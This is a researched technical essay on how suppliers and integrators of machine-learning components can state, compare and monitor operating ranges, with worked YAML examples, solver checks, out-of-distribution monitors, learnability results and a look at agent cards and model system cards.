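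Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that reads YAML files similar to OpenODD's, though not yet fully aligned with version 1.0.0. In that notation, the supplier of an invented pedestrian detector might write:

```yaml
tested_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    speed: <= 60 km/h
    rain: <= 5 mm/h
    light:
      - day
      - night
```

`INCLUDE_AND` means that all three conditions must hold, and the entries under `light` are alternatives.

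### A worked comparison

Suppose a company wants to use this detector in delivery vans and describes its city in the same terms.

| Attribute | Supplier's file | Integrator's file | Inside the supplier's range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 50 km/h | Yes |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm/h | Up to 8 mm/h | Not above 5 mm/h |
| Light | Day, night | Day, night | Yes |

The company could ask the supplier for tests in heavier rain, or stop its vans when rain exceeds 5 mm an hour. If it stops the vans, all three rows match.

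A program can compare the two ranges by searching for a situation that belongs to T but not to S. ASAM's concept paper writes this difference between two ODDs as one ODD "AND NOT" the other. VeriODD already implements most of this check. It translates YAML into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. If no values satisfy "T and not S", all the integrator's conditions lie within the supplier's range. Otherwise, Z3 can give an example that doesn't, such as a van driving at 40 km/h by day in 7 mm of rain an hour.

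Rafie and colleagues describe two simpler checks. One looks for contradictions within an ODD, and the other tests a single situation against it. In their example, a parking assistant needs a space longer than 12 metres on a curve, and must not park on the shoulder if the surface is snowy or has puddles. The tool correctly rejects a 13-metre space on a snowy shoulder. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, up to 5,000, even for an ODD with 1,000 variables.

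The single-situation check tests only whether the given facts are compatible with the ODD. If the description of the parking space left out the surface, Z3 could set it to dry and accept the space. A search for counterexamples is safer, because Z3 could then set the surface to snow and would report the problem.

A solver cannot determine whether two companies use a word to mean the same thing. ASAM's paper compares a city where traffic moves at up to 60 km/h with a vehicle whose top speed is 50 km/h. It rejects the vehicle because it cannot handle cyclists, dense traffic, fog or snow. The vehicle's speed is not a reason for rejection, because the 60 km/h refers to other vehicles. A program that compared two fields named "speed" would wrongly report a mismatch.

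A false match is more dangerous. One example in the paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm an hour with drops over 1 mm across, whereas Khastgir's bands start heavy rain at 7.6 mm an hour. If the supplier used the first definition and the integrator the second, both could exclude "heavy rain" and the files would match. The vans would then drive in large-drop rain at 6 mm an hour, which the supplier had never tested.

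Templates can prevent some of these errors. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO attributes into a template with built-in checks, written in Apple's configuration language Pkl. For example, the template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and requires the user to state whether traffic drives on the left or the right. But if the user gives no lane width, the template fills in 2.7 metres. Such defaults are convenient in a design document, but they are risky in a statement of evidence because a reader cannot distinguish them from tested conditions.

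### The combination nobody tested

All three rows in the van example match once the company limits operation to rain of at most 5 mm an hour. But the supplier may have tested the detector in rain by day and on dry nights, and never in rain at night.

| | Dry | Rain up to 5 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Tested | Tested |
| Night | Tested | Not tested |

Each line of the supplier's file is true, but together the lines cover all four cells, because `INCLUDE_AND` allows any combination of the listed values. The program's check will therefore pass, and the vans will drive on rainy nights, when wet roads reflect headlights and drops on the lens scatter the light.

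The supplier can correct the file by excluding the combination:

```yaml
rain_at_night:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    light: night
    rain: > 0 mm/h

validated_range:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - tested_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - rain_at_night
```

The solver would now find a counterexample immediately, such as 40 km/h at night in 3 mm of rain an hour. The format can express the gap and the solver can find it, but somebody at the supplier has to notice it first. Gaps get harder to notice as attributes are added. With ten yes-or-no attributes, two test drives can cover both values of every attribute and still leave 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations untested.

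### Assumptions of use

Carmakers already have a procedure for parts that suppliers develop without knowing which vehicle will use them. ISO 26262, the main standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle, develops the part to fit them, and lists them in a safety manual as assumptions of use.

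Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chipmaker's safety manual, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption on the list. Renesas, another chipmaker, gives typical examples, including the assumed use of the part and protections the rest of the system must provide, such as error checks on messages. An assumption that does not fit the new vehicle triggers an impact analysis.

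Contracts also often oblige suppliers to follow the procedure. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry association ZVEI, notes that vehicle approval does not depend on ISO 26262 but that most contracts with suppliers of car electronics require compliance with it.

Assumptions of use suit conditions that the integrator controls. An integrator can add a missing error check, but it cannot make the city's weather resemble the supplier's test data. ISO 26262 also gives little help with such data. One engineer in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the standard gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. Another said that it does not cover whether data are representative.

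### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in mass-produced road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a stop-sign detector.

Hawkins describes the detector's inputs in two ways. The semantic input space is the ODD, written with the ISO 34503 attributes. The syntactic input space covers the sensor data, including its format, image size and resolution. An integrator can therefore check the camera's data as well as conditions such as the weather. Software in front of the detector may also reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of camera damage, and the vehicle can then enter a safe state.

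The specification's most useful rule for an integrator is that a component's developers must tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. They must also list the component's known insufficiencies and the inputs to which each applies. Such a list is a declaration of limitation, and for the pedestrian detector it could include "rain at night".

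The list can contain only what the developers have found, and an average can hide poor performance in some conditions. One of Hawkins's requirements is that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. A detector that did badly at night could still pass if nearly all the frames were taken in daytime.

### Tracing between datasets and ODDs

A supplier could find the missing combination by linking its ODD to its recordings. Rabe proposes such links in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, so that an engineer can look up the recordings that support a condition or the conditions that a recording represents.

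Rabe divides the ODD into scenarios, each of which combines the vehicle's own movement, other road users and the surroundings. Let D be the whole dataset and D(s) the recordings that match scenario s. Rabe wants to check three properties, which in symbols are roughly:

- Completeness: |D(s)| ≥ 1 for every scenario.
- Sufficient support: |D(s)| ≥ n for every scenario, where n is a minimum that the developers choose.
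- Distribution: |D(s)| / |D| is close to how often the scenario occurs in use.

Rain at night would fail the completeness check, because D(s) would be empty. But the check works only if the recordings have labels for rain and light. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) found that public driving datasets rarely record the exact weather and at best give a general indication. Engineers can partly reconstruct the weather from a recording's time and place, using the weather service Open-Meteo. It calculates past weather from models, so it may miss a short shower over one street. Map data can supply road types, but there is no comparable archive of past roadworks.

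Kroth and colleagues propose comparing the operational design domain (ODD) that designers define with the one that a dataset covers, then planning new drives to fill the gaps. Rabe expects tracing to let developers discard many recordings without losing performance. Neither proposal has much evidence yet, and Rabe's experiments on three public datasets are still to come.

### What the files leave out

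An integrator would need to know much more than the stated range, as interviews in *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) show. The researchers spoke to 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and a company that labels data, and found no common way of specifying data or labels. A typical customer requirement was that the system should "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", which gives a supplier no usable limit. The operational design domain (ODD) was also unsettled at the start of a project, and the companies worked it out together as tests revealed what the system could not do. A range file would therefore have to be updated and compared again whenever the ODD changed.

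The most serious omission is how often each condition occurs. One of the ten people whom Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Some companies do specify this, and an engineer in the larger study described writing the distribution and quantity of the required data in Word documents. An ODD boundary cannot express such requirements, because it only marks each situation as inside or outside. ASAM's concept paper made probabilities an optional extension, and ASAM's description of version 1.0.0 does not mention them. The invented vehicle classifier would pass a containment check for day and night no matter how many of the integrator's images were taken at night.

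Wiesbrock suggests that a customer give the developer a requirements document containing an ODD with probabilities and the required quality. Both sides could then test against the same mixture of conditions. An integrator would still have to decide how large a difference in frequencies it could accept.

Sensor details are easier to add, because OpenODD lets users extend the list of attributes. Kroth and colleagues include the sensor set-up in their description of a dataset because cameras can sit higher on trucks and trams than on cars, and the different viewpoint may make a model trained on car data less accurate. If the supplier's and integrator's files list only roads, weather and light, they could match perfectly even though the supplier tested on cars and the integrator builds trucks.

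Labels can also differ in meaning. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about the rules for labelling driving data. The rules were often ambiguous and sometimes changed in the middle of a project. For example, it could be unclear whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian. If a supplier's labellers left construction workers out, a detector that missed them would not score any lower in the tests. The supplier and the integrator could both list "pedestrians" and never discover that they meant different things. Labellers may also disagree with one another. An engineer in the study by Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues thought that giving the same type of object different classes in different images was a bigger problem than drawing outlines a few pixels off.

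Suppliers may also keep some of this information secret. One engineer told Heyn, Knauss and colleagues that a model was a black box because "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". Developers of self-driving cars interviewed for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) feared that sharing safety data would reveal how they defined safety, how they had built their machine-learning systems and where their vehicles were most likely to fail. A range file reveals far less than the recordings, but an entry such as "not tested in rain at night" still reveals a weakness to competitors. A confidentiality agreement would reduce that risk. An independent assessor could also check the file against the recordings, so the integrator would not have to take the supplier's word or see the data.

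### Use so far

There is little public evidence that companies use machine-readable ranges outside pilots. ASAM lists 22 participants in the project that produced OpenODD, including Volkswagen, Bosch, the UK's weather service and Oxfordshire County Council. A council could describe its own streets, so the list shows interest from both sides of the comparison, but participants do not necessarily use the format. Rafie and colleagues report that VeriODD worked on a carmaker's own files, which a confidentiality agreement prevents them from publishing. Skoglund and colleagues developed their template in an EU-funded research project.

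None of these works describes a carmaker accepting or rejecting a production component after comparing two such files, but the manuals of chips on sale already include assumptions of use. A supplier could start now by attaching a range file to its safety manual, whose assumptions the integrator already has a duty to check.

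## Can a component detect that its inputs have left the range?

Comparing a supplier's range file with an integrator's can prevent a bad match before a product goes into service. Conditions can still change during operation, for example when fog comes in or a camera gets dirty, so the system also needs a runtime monitor to check whether inputs or conditions are still within the stated range. A monitor can compare measured conditions, such as altitude, with the limits in an operational design domain (ODD). It can also score each input by how far it differs from the training data, or collect many inputs and test whether their distribution has changed.

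### Checking measured conditions

Engineers can generate a monitor from a written ODD. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe doing this at the German Aerospace Center for a drone whose learned component looks for people on a landing pad. The training images limited the ODD to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll of up to 10 degrees either way. People would look too small in the picture from above that altitude range and too big from below it.

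The method has four steps:

1. An engineer enters the limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a YAML file.
2. A script turns each limit into a trigger, such as "altitude below 20 metres", in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data.
3. An engineer matches each name in the ODD to the corresponding name in the drone's log.
4. RTLola reads the log and reports every violation. The same triggers can also run on board during a flight.

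The monitor detected an altitude violation in the log of a real test flight. The researchers also tried it on simulated flights in which they deliberately steered an airliner outside its limits. These tests show that the translation works, but they don't measure how often the monitor is wrong.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The ODD specifies height above the ground, while the drone logs height above sea level, in millimetres. The published triggers fire below 200 and above 230 metres, which fits a landing site 180 metres above sea level. If the drone flew from a site at 190 metres and nobody changed the triggers, it could descend to 10 metres above the ground without an alarm. Torens and colleagues suggest treating the first altitude in each log as zero, which would avoid this.

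An operational design domain (ODD) can include conditions, such as cloudiness or an urban environment, that a drone may have no direct way to measure. If nothing on board can determine whether a condition holds, the researchers conclude that the component cannot be used safely. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, instead train a monitor to predict from a sequence of sensor measurements whether the system is about to leave its ODD. This monitor is also learned, so it too has a limited operating range.

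### Scoring single inputs

Out-of-distribution detection examines the input itself, so it may detect problems such as dirt on the lens, which a monitor that checks altitude and speed cannot. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* includes a simple version for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The researchers calculated four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. They fitted a curve to the values of each property and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects a new image if any property falls in the extremes. Because it checks each property separately, much like the minimum-maximum rule for computing a range, it also accepts untested combinations of ordinary values.

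The researchers compared this image monitor with two others. A position monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the ODD. A model monitor examines the detection model's internal values just before the output for signs that the model is wrong, whether or not the image is unusual. To build it, the researchers recorded these values whenever the model correctly found a runway in training, divided them into groups and drew a box around each group. The monitor treats a detection as suspect if its values fall outside every box.

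The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The model made a mistake on about a fifth of the images. All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,212 images.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
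| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the model's mistakes, but the model was still wrong on 18% of the images that all three accepted, compared with 20% without any monitor. The position monitor rejected 20.5% of the images, and the model was wrong on 22% of those. Among the images that the image monitor rejected, the error rate was 21%. Rejecting images at random would have done almost as well as either of these monitors. Only the model monitor picked out mistakes at a clearly higher rate, with the model wrong on 38% of the images it rejected. The researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another, but these figures are less encouraging.

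The position monitor is meant to enforce the ODD, not to predict mistakes. The image monitor is meant to catch abnormal images, which were rare in this test, so the researchers corrupted the images in five ways, each at three strengths. The position monitor could not detect the corruption because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

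| Corruption | Model wrong | Image monitor: wrong rejected | Image monitor: right rejected | Model monitor: wrong rejected | Model monitor: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Defocus, strong | 61.6 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

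The image monitor rejected every picture with strong noise, brightness or defocus, which is useful when the model is wrong on most of them. The model monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, caught only about 6% of the mistakes caused by strong noise. Neither monitor caught frosted blur. The image monitor rejected 19% of moderately blurred pictures, the same share as for ordinary pictures, although the blur had nearly doubled the model's errors. Evidently, this kind of blur barely changes the four properties the monitor checks.

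The researchers themselves consider the number of false alarms too high for safety-critical use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model can still be right on an unfamiliar input. Strong fog made the image monitor reject 95% of the pictures, but the model would have been right on 70% of the rejected ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, since the colour is irrelevant to the task, but a neural network is often very uncertain there. The review calls for detectors that ignore such differences.

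A model can also give wrong answers on familiar inputs, as the 18% error rate on accepted runway images shows. It may have failed to learn something in its training data, or concept shift may have changed the correct label. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as meaning "safe".

The review covers well over a hundred publications and finds no method that works everywhere. In one comparison it cites, the best method overall was one of the oldest, which rejects an input if the model gives its most likely answer too low a probability, but it was not the best on every model and dataset. Detectors are much better at recognising inputs that are very different from the training data than inputs that look similar but mean something else. Few publications state how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give the worst case, which matters in a moving vehicle.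 Most measure how unfamiliar data affect the learned component but not the whole system.

### Testing a batch

Scoring inputs one at a time cannot reveal a change in their proportions. The invented vehicle classifier does much worse at night, and night images made up 5% of its test data. An integrator's camera takes half of its pictures at night, so the classifier makes errors more often than it did in testing, even though no single night image is unfamiliar.

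A test on a batch of inputs can detect that they have left the range. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a test that compares the batch's moments, which are averages of the variables and of their products, with those of the training distribution. For the classifier, let n be 1 for a night image and 0 for a day image. The average of n in the supplier's data is 0.05, so a batch of 100 new images should normally contain between one and nine night images, and a batch with 50 would fail the test.

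The average product of two variables can reveal new combinations of conditions. Let n be 1 if an image was taken at night and 0 if by day, and let r be 1 if it is raining and 0 if it is dry. If the supplier tested in rain only by day, the average of n × r in its data is 0. An integrator's batch could have the usual amounts of darkness and rain, but if its average of n × r is 0.02, then 2% of the images show rainy nights, which the supplier never tested.

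There can be too many averages to check. Ten variables form 45 pairs, but the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph form more than 11 billion. Developers therefore have to choose a few properties first, and may leave out the one that matters. A batch test is also slow. If it needs 100 images, a vehicle has already acted on the first 99 by the time the last one arrives. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several lengths of time, because a lighting failure in a warehouse is sudden while the crops around a farm robot change over weeks.

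### How often an alarm is right

When out-of-range inputs are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of inputs are out of range, and a monitor flags 95% of them but also flags 5% of the in-range inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are out of range, and the monitor flags 95 of these. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 in-range inputs, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

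The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be right. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, the original monitor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. An integrator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but successive pictures of a scene are nearly identical, so a harmless oddity can trigger an alarm in all of them.

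Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify a detector by its false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" one. That is much better, but given a specification such as 5% false alarms at 95% detection, the integrator still needs to know how common bad inputs will be, and usually has to guess. Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new data, as they did for detectors of machine-written text.

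### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether better algorithms could solve the problem. It defines detection as learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on ordinary inputs, approaches the performance of the best available detector as its training data grow. The algorithm must do this for every kind of out-of-distribution input under consideration.

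Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs is impossible if they can overlap with ordinary inputs. The best decision about an input that could come from either source depends on how often each source produces it, and the training data contain only ordinary inputs. Learning can be impossible even without overlap. In that case, detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works in all situations.

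Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a detector can learn to recognize out-of-distribution inputs when a gap separates them from ordinary ones. If every out-of-distribution input is more than a distance τ from every ordinary input, the detector can accept an input that lies within τ of some training example and reject any other. It then never accepts an out-of-distribution input, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the ordinary region.

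But somebody has to know τ, and cases with almost no gap are the hard ones. Filling the region may also take an enormous number of examples, since dividing each of ten variables into ten steps gives 10 billion cells.

### Guarantees with rejection

Other researchers give up on recognising unfamiliar inputs as such and try only to limit the mistakes. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, start with labelled examples from the training distribution P and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use, Q. An adversary may even have chosen Q. Their method returns a classifier and a set of inputs that it accepts. With high probability,

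Rej_P + Err_Q ≤ ε,

where Rej_P is the share of inputs from P that it rejects, Err_Q is the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and gets wrong, and ε is a small number that shrinks as the data grow.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for a second one that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. Because both fit the training labels equally well, Rejectron rejects all inputs on which they differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. In the experiment with stars and moons, classifying by shape and classifying by location gave the same answers on the training images. If both rules were available to Rejectron, it would reject images in which the shapes had moved and the rules therefore disagreed.

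The guarantee has several conditions and costs:

- The correct labelling rule must belong to a known family of limited complexity and must not change, which excludes concept shift. If even the best rule in the family is wrong in 1% of cases, the achievable bound rises to roughly 10%.
- Without distribution shift, four times as much data cuts the bound to about a quarter. Here it only halves it, and the researchers proved that no method can do fundamentally better.
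- The method needs a batch from Q. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that such unlabelled examples are necessary, so the guarantee cannot protect the first input after a change.
- It may reject many inputs from Q. Their share can exceed Rej_P by up to the total variation distance between P and Q, which runs from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. Without any overlap, the method may reject everything.

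Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against using the method when it would mainly reject inputs from one group of people, for example if a face classifier was trained mostly on light-skinned faces.

The algorithm from Klivans and colleagues accepts or rejects the whole batch. If it accepts, its classifier has low error on Q with high probability, whatever Q is. It must also usually accept if Q equals P. It need not accept if Q differs from P harmlessly, so it may reject a batch that the classifier would have handled well.

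They wanted to make this fast enough to compute, and succeeded for simple classifiers, such as small decision trees or rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. These results require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For some other families of rules, they proved that any algorithm of this type needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. If no rule in the family fits both P and Q, the guaranteed error also grows with λ, the lowest total error that any single rule has on P and Q. An integrator cannot measure λ without labels from Q.

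*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2025) extended the approach to neural networks. The fastest version covers networks with one hidden layer, but vision models in products often have dozens, so integrators cannot yet use these results to test a purchased component.

### What to do after an alarm

A system can reject a suspect input, switch to a fallback, ask a person, or continue with a warning. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example with 590 alarms, rejecting every flagged input loses 495 good ones to stop 95 bad ones. That is worthwhile if processing a bad input does more than about 5.2 times as much harm as losing a good one. It probably does for a vehicle's pedestrian detector, but perhaps not for a photo archive, where a warning would be enough. Asking a person works only if alarms are rare or usually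 right, and Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust the system.

Ariane 5's inertial unit detected that a conversion had failed, but it then shut down. Continuing with a wrong value would have been far less harmful, because the value was for an alignment that was no longer needed.

A fallback can be another component with a different range. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, by Torens, Schirmer and Durak, proposes a method for choosing among such components. For example, a drone might have a laser altimeter that works up to 30 metres and a satellite-based one that works from 15 to 1,000 metres. The method lists the altitudes the drone could reach in the next step and switches on the smallest set of instruments that covers them all. At 30 metres, the drone could next be at 25, 30 or 35. The laser altimeter would fail at 35,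 so the method selects the satellite-based one.

The same method can switch between learned components. In the researchers' example, the first person detector works at altitudes up to 20 metres, the second from 20 to 50 and the third from 40 to 60. A manufacturer could add the third without retraining or recertifying the others, which is a considerable advantage in aviation. But the method has nothing to switch to when no component covers the current conditions. The low-altitude detector is limited to 5 m/s, so a drone flying at 15 metres and 8 m/s has no valid detector. The researchers would have to forbid that state or add another component. They also assume that components switch on instantly, and they haven't tested the method in flight yet.

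### Contracts that run with the model

A supplier could deliver the checks and the responses together with the component. *MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a contract, written in a YAML file, from which a tool generates a wrapper, a program that surrounds the model and checks every input and output. The idea comes from design by contract, but the contract can also include uncertain conditions, such as "these data resemble the training data". The tool trains a separate model to estimate whether such a condition holds.

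Their sample contract is for a model that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. One precondition requires a particular arrangement of electrodes and 256 measurements per second, and a postcondition requires the output probabilities to add up to one. A violation of either stops the program. Another precondition requires the inputs to match the distribution of the training data. An out-of-distribution detector checks this with a confidence threshold of 0.95, but a violation only logs a warning.

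An MLGuard contract is more useful than a model card because software enforces it. It would also make the supplier choose a response in advance, which the integrator could then review. Despite its name, the distribution check scores individual recordings, so it could miss a change in the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues presented MLGuard as a research plan, without experiments, so they did not measure how often such a contract would raise false alarms.

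The check that matters most for range also triggers the weakest response. Wong and colleagues point out that a model trained on adults may not work on children. A child's recording with the right electrodes and sampling rate would pass the format check. Even if the detector flagged the difference, the doctor would still receive a result, and the warning would go to a log file.

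## Can a general-purpose model state an operating range?

A supplier can state an operating range for a seizure detector because the detector has one task and one kind of input. A large language model accepts any text, and customers use the same model to translate contracts, repair programs and answer medical questions. Its range would have to cover tasks as well as inputs. A Polish invoice may be within range for finding the total but outside it for detecting fraud.

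Suppliers also withhold much of what an outsider would need to estimate a range. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Benchmark results are public, but they cover only a few of the ways customers use a model.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not be a single general agent. Developers could instead build many services that each deliver a bounded result for a particular task with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test the design, and others might develop new services.

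Stated ranges would matter a lot in such a system, because most services would get their inputs from other services. Drexler's proposal assumes that someone can describe each task well enough to train a service for it and check the result. But a task can be bounded without any limit on its inputs. "Translate this document into German" has a clear end but doesn't specify which source languages, subjects and lengths the service can handle.

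An older objection that applies to the proposal comes from Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argued that systems that only answer questions would lose out to agents, because agents act without waiting for people and learn faster by choosing their own data. Drexler answered such arguments by saying that services can also plan and act within their tasks, so customers would gain little from merging them into one agent. He added that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task, since a good translator has to know a lot about the world but only translates.

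Many companies now build narrow agents on a few general models. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one shared platform. Somebody chose a task for each agent, although the underlying model has no set task.

### What agents and tools declare

Two open protocols let such services find and use one another. Agent2Agent (A2A) handles communication between independent agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. In August 2026 A2A moved to the foundation that already hosted MCP, which could push the industry towards more modular systems, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

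An A2A agent publishes an agent card, which other agents read before they give it a task. An MCP server publishes a description of each tool. The table compares the fields in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of A2A, with those in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026.

| What an integrator needs to know | Agent card | Tool description |
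|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name, description, and skills with keywords and sample requests | Name, title, description |
| Input format | Media types, such as text or images | A schema with the name and type of each parameter |
| Output format | Media types | An optional schema |
| Side effects | No field | Optional annotations, such as "read only" |
| Tested conditions | No field | No field |
| Frequency of each condition in the tests | No field | No field |

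The skills listed on an agent's card come closest to stating an operating range. Google Cloud describes them as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for evidence of this. Version 1.0, which the Agentic AI Foundation dates to March 2026, added signed cards. A signature lets a reader check who issued a card and whether anyone has altered it, but a signed card can still list a skill that nobody has tested.

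MCP's input schema can express simple limits, such as a minimum and a maximum for any number, so it could have held the limit on Ariane's horizontal bias. MCP also marks error reports as errors, so a program need not treat one as a result, the way Ariane's main computer did. But these features help only with limits that a programmer knows about. In the specification's example of a weather tool, the input is text described as "City name or zip code". A speech-translation tool could accept a Tibetan recording as readily as an English one.

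Developers can put limits in the free-text descriptions instead. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that 65% of the tool descriptions gave only the basic function. Parameter descriptions were better, and 77% included a constraint. But any input requirement counts as a constraint, so the share that mentions a limit found by testing may be much lower. A language model also usually reads these descriptions and decides by itself whether to call the tool, and it may overlook a caveat.

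A2A does have room for a proper range, because a card can declare extensions to the protocol. The supplier of an invented invoice reader could add this one:

```json
{
  "uri": "urn:example:validated-range",
  "description": "Share of invoices read correctly in tests",
  "required": true,
  "params": {
    "tested": [
      {"language": "English", "invoices": 4000, "correct": 0.97},
      {"language": "Polish", "invoices": 150, "correct": 0.88}
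    ],
    "other_languages": "refuse"
  }
}
```

If `required` is true, any client must understand and comply with the extension. The supplier's overall accuracy is 96.7%, but a company with equal numbers of English and Polish invoices could calculate from the card that it should expect about 92.5%. The company could also see that the Polish figure is based on only 150 invoices, so its margin of error is about 5 points either way.

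The main obstacle is that few organisations publish usable agent cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations with a card in August 2026, but only ten had one that a standard client could read.

### What a system card covers

Leading laboratories publish a long report, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's most recent card describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card using the card's section numbers, which run from biological threats and other severe risks to cyberattacks, safeguards and the safety of agents. That order suits a reader who wants to know whether the model is dangerous better than it suits an integrator who wants to know whether the model can, for example, read an 80-page contract in Polish.

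Anthropic's cards contain some information about languages, input lengths and tasks. The contents list of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section of about one page on factual errors in multiple languages. The June card, *Claude Fable 5*, lists coding, reasoning, vision, life sciences and "long-context agentic tasks" among the areas tested. The September card for version 5.1 reports cyber results by benchmark, such as ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz. A benchmark's name identifies a sample of tasks, but a single score does not show how accuracy changes with a document's length or language.

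The June card also contains one statement that works much like an operating range. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with added classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Its scores are close to Mythos 5's where the classifiers do not trigger, and similar to those of an older model, Opus 4.8, where they do. A company that works in biology can conclude that it may get a weaker system than a company that writes accounting software. The biology company would still have to measure how often its own requests trigger the classifiers.

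Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest models as designed for "the most daunting technical challenges". This describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the models could still fail at an easy task in an untested language.

### Does broad training make a range unnecessary?

The argument against stating a range is that a model trained on almost everything rarely receives an unfamiliar input. Some of the 2026 results on speech translation support this. Gemini 3.1 did better on three Nigerian languages than a model fine-tuned for each of them. A supplier that listed only the languages it had specifically trained its model for would have excluded uses that work.

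Gemini 3 Flash translated written Tibetan fairly well but failed almost completely on Tibetan recordings. A buyer who knew only that the model accepts audio and handles Tibetan would have had no reason to expect the failure.

Output formats cause similar unexpected failures, as GPT-5.6 Sol's formatting lapses showed, so a model's operating range can also depend on whether a person or a program reads its replies. Broad training seems to make failures rarer, but these examples suggest it does not make them easy to predict.

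### Does the range belong to the deployment?

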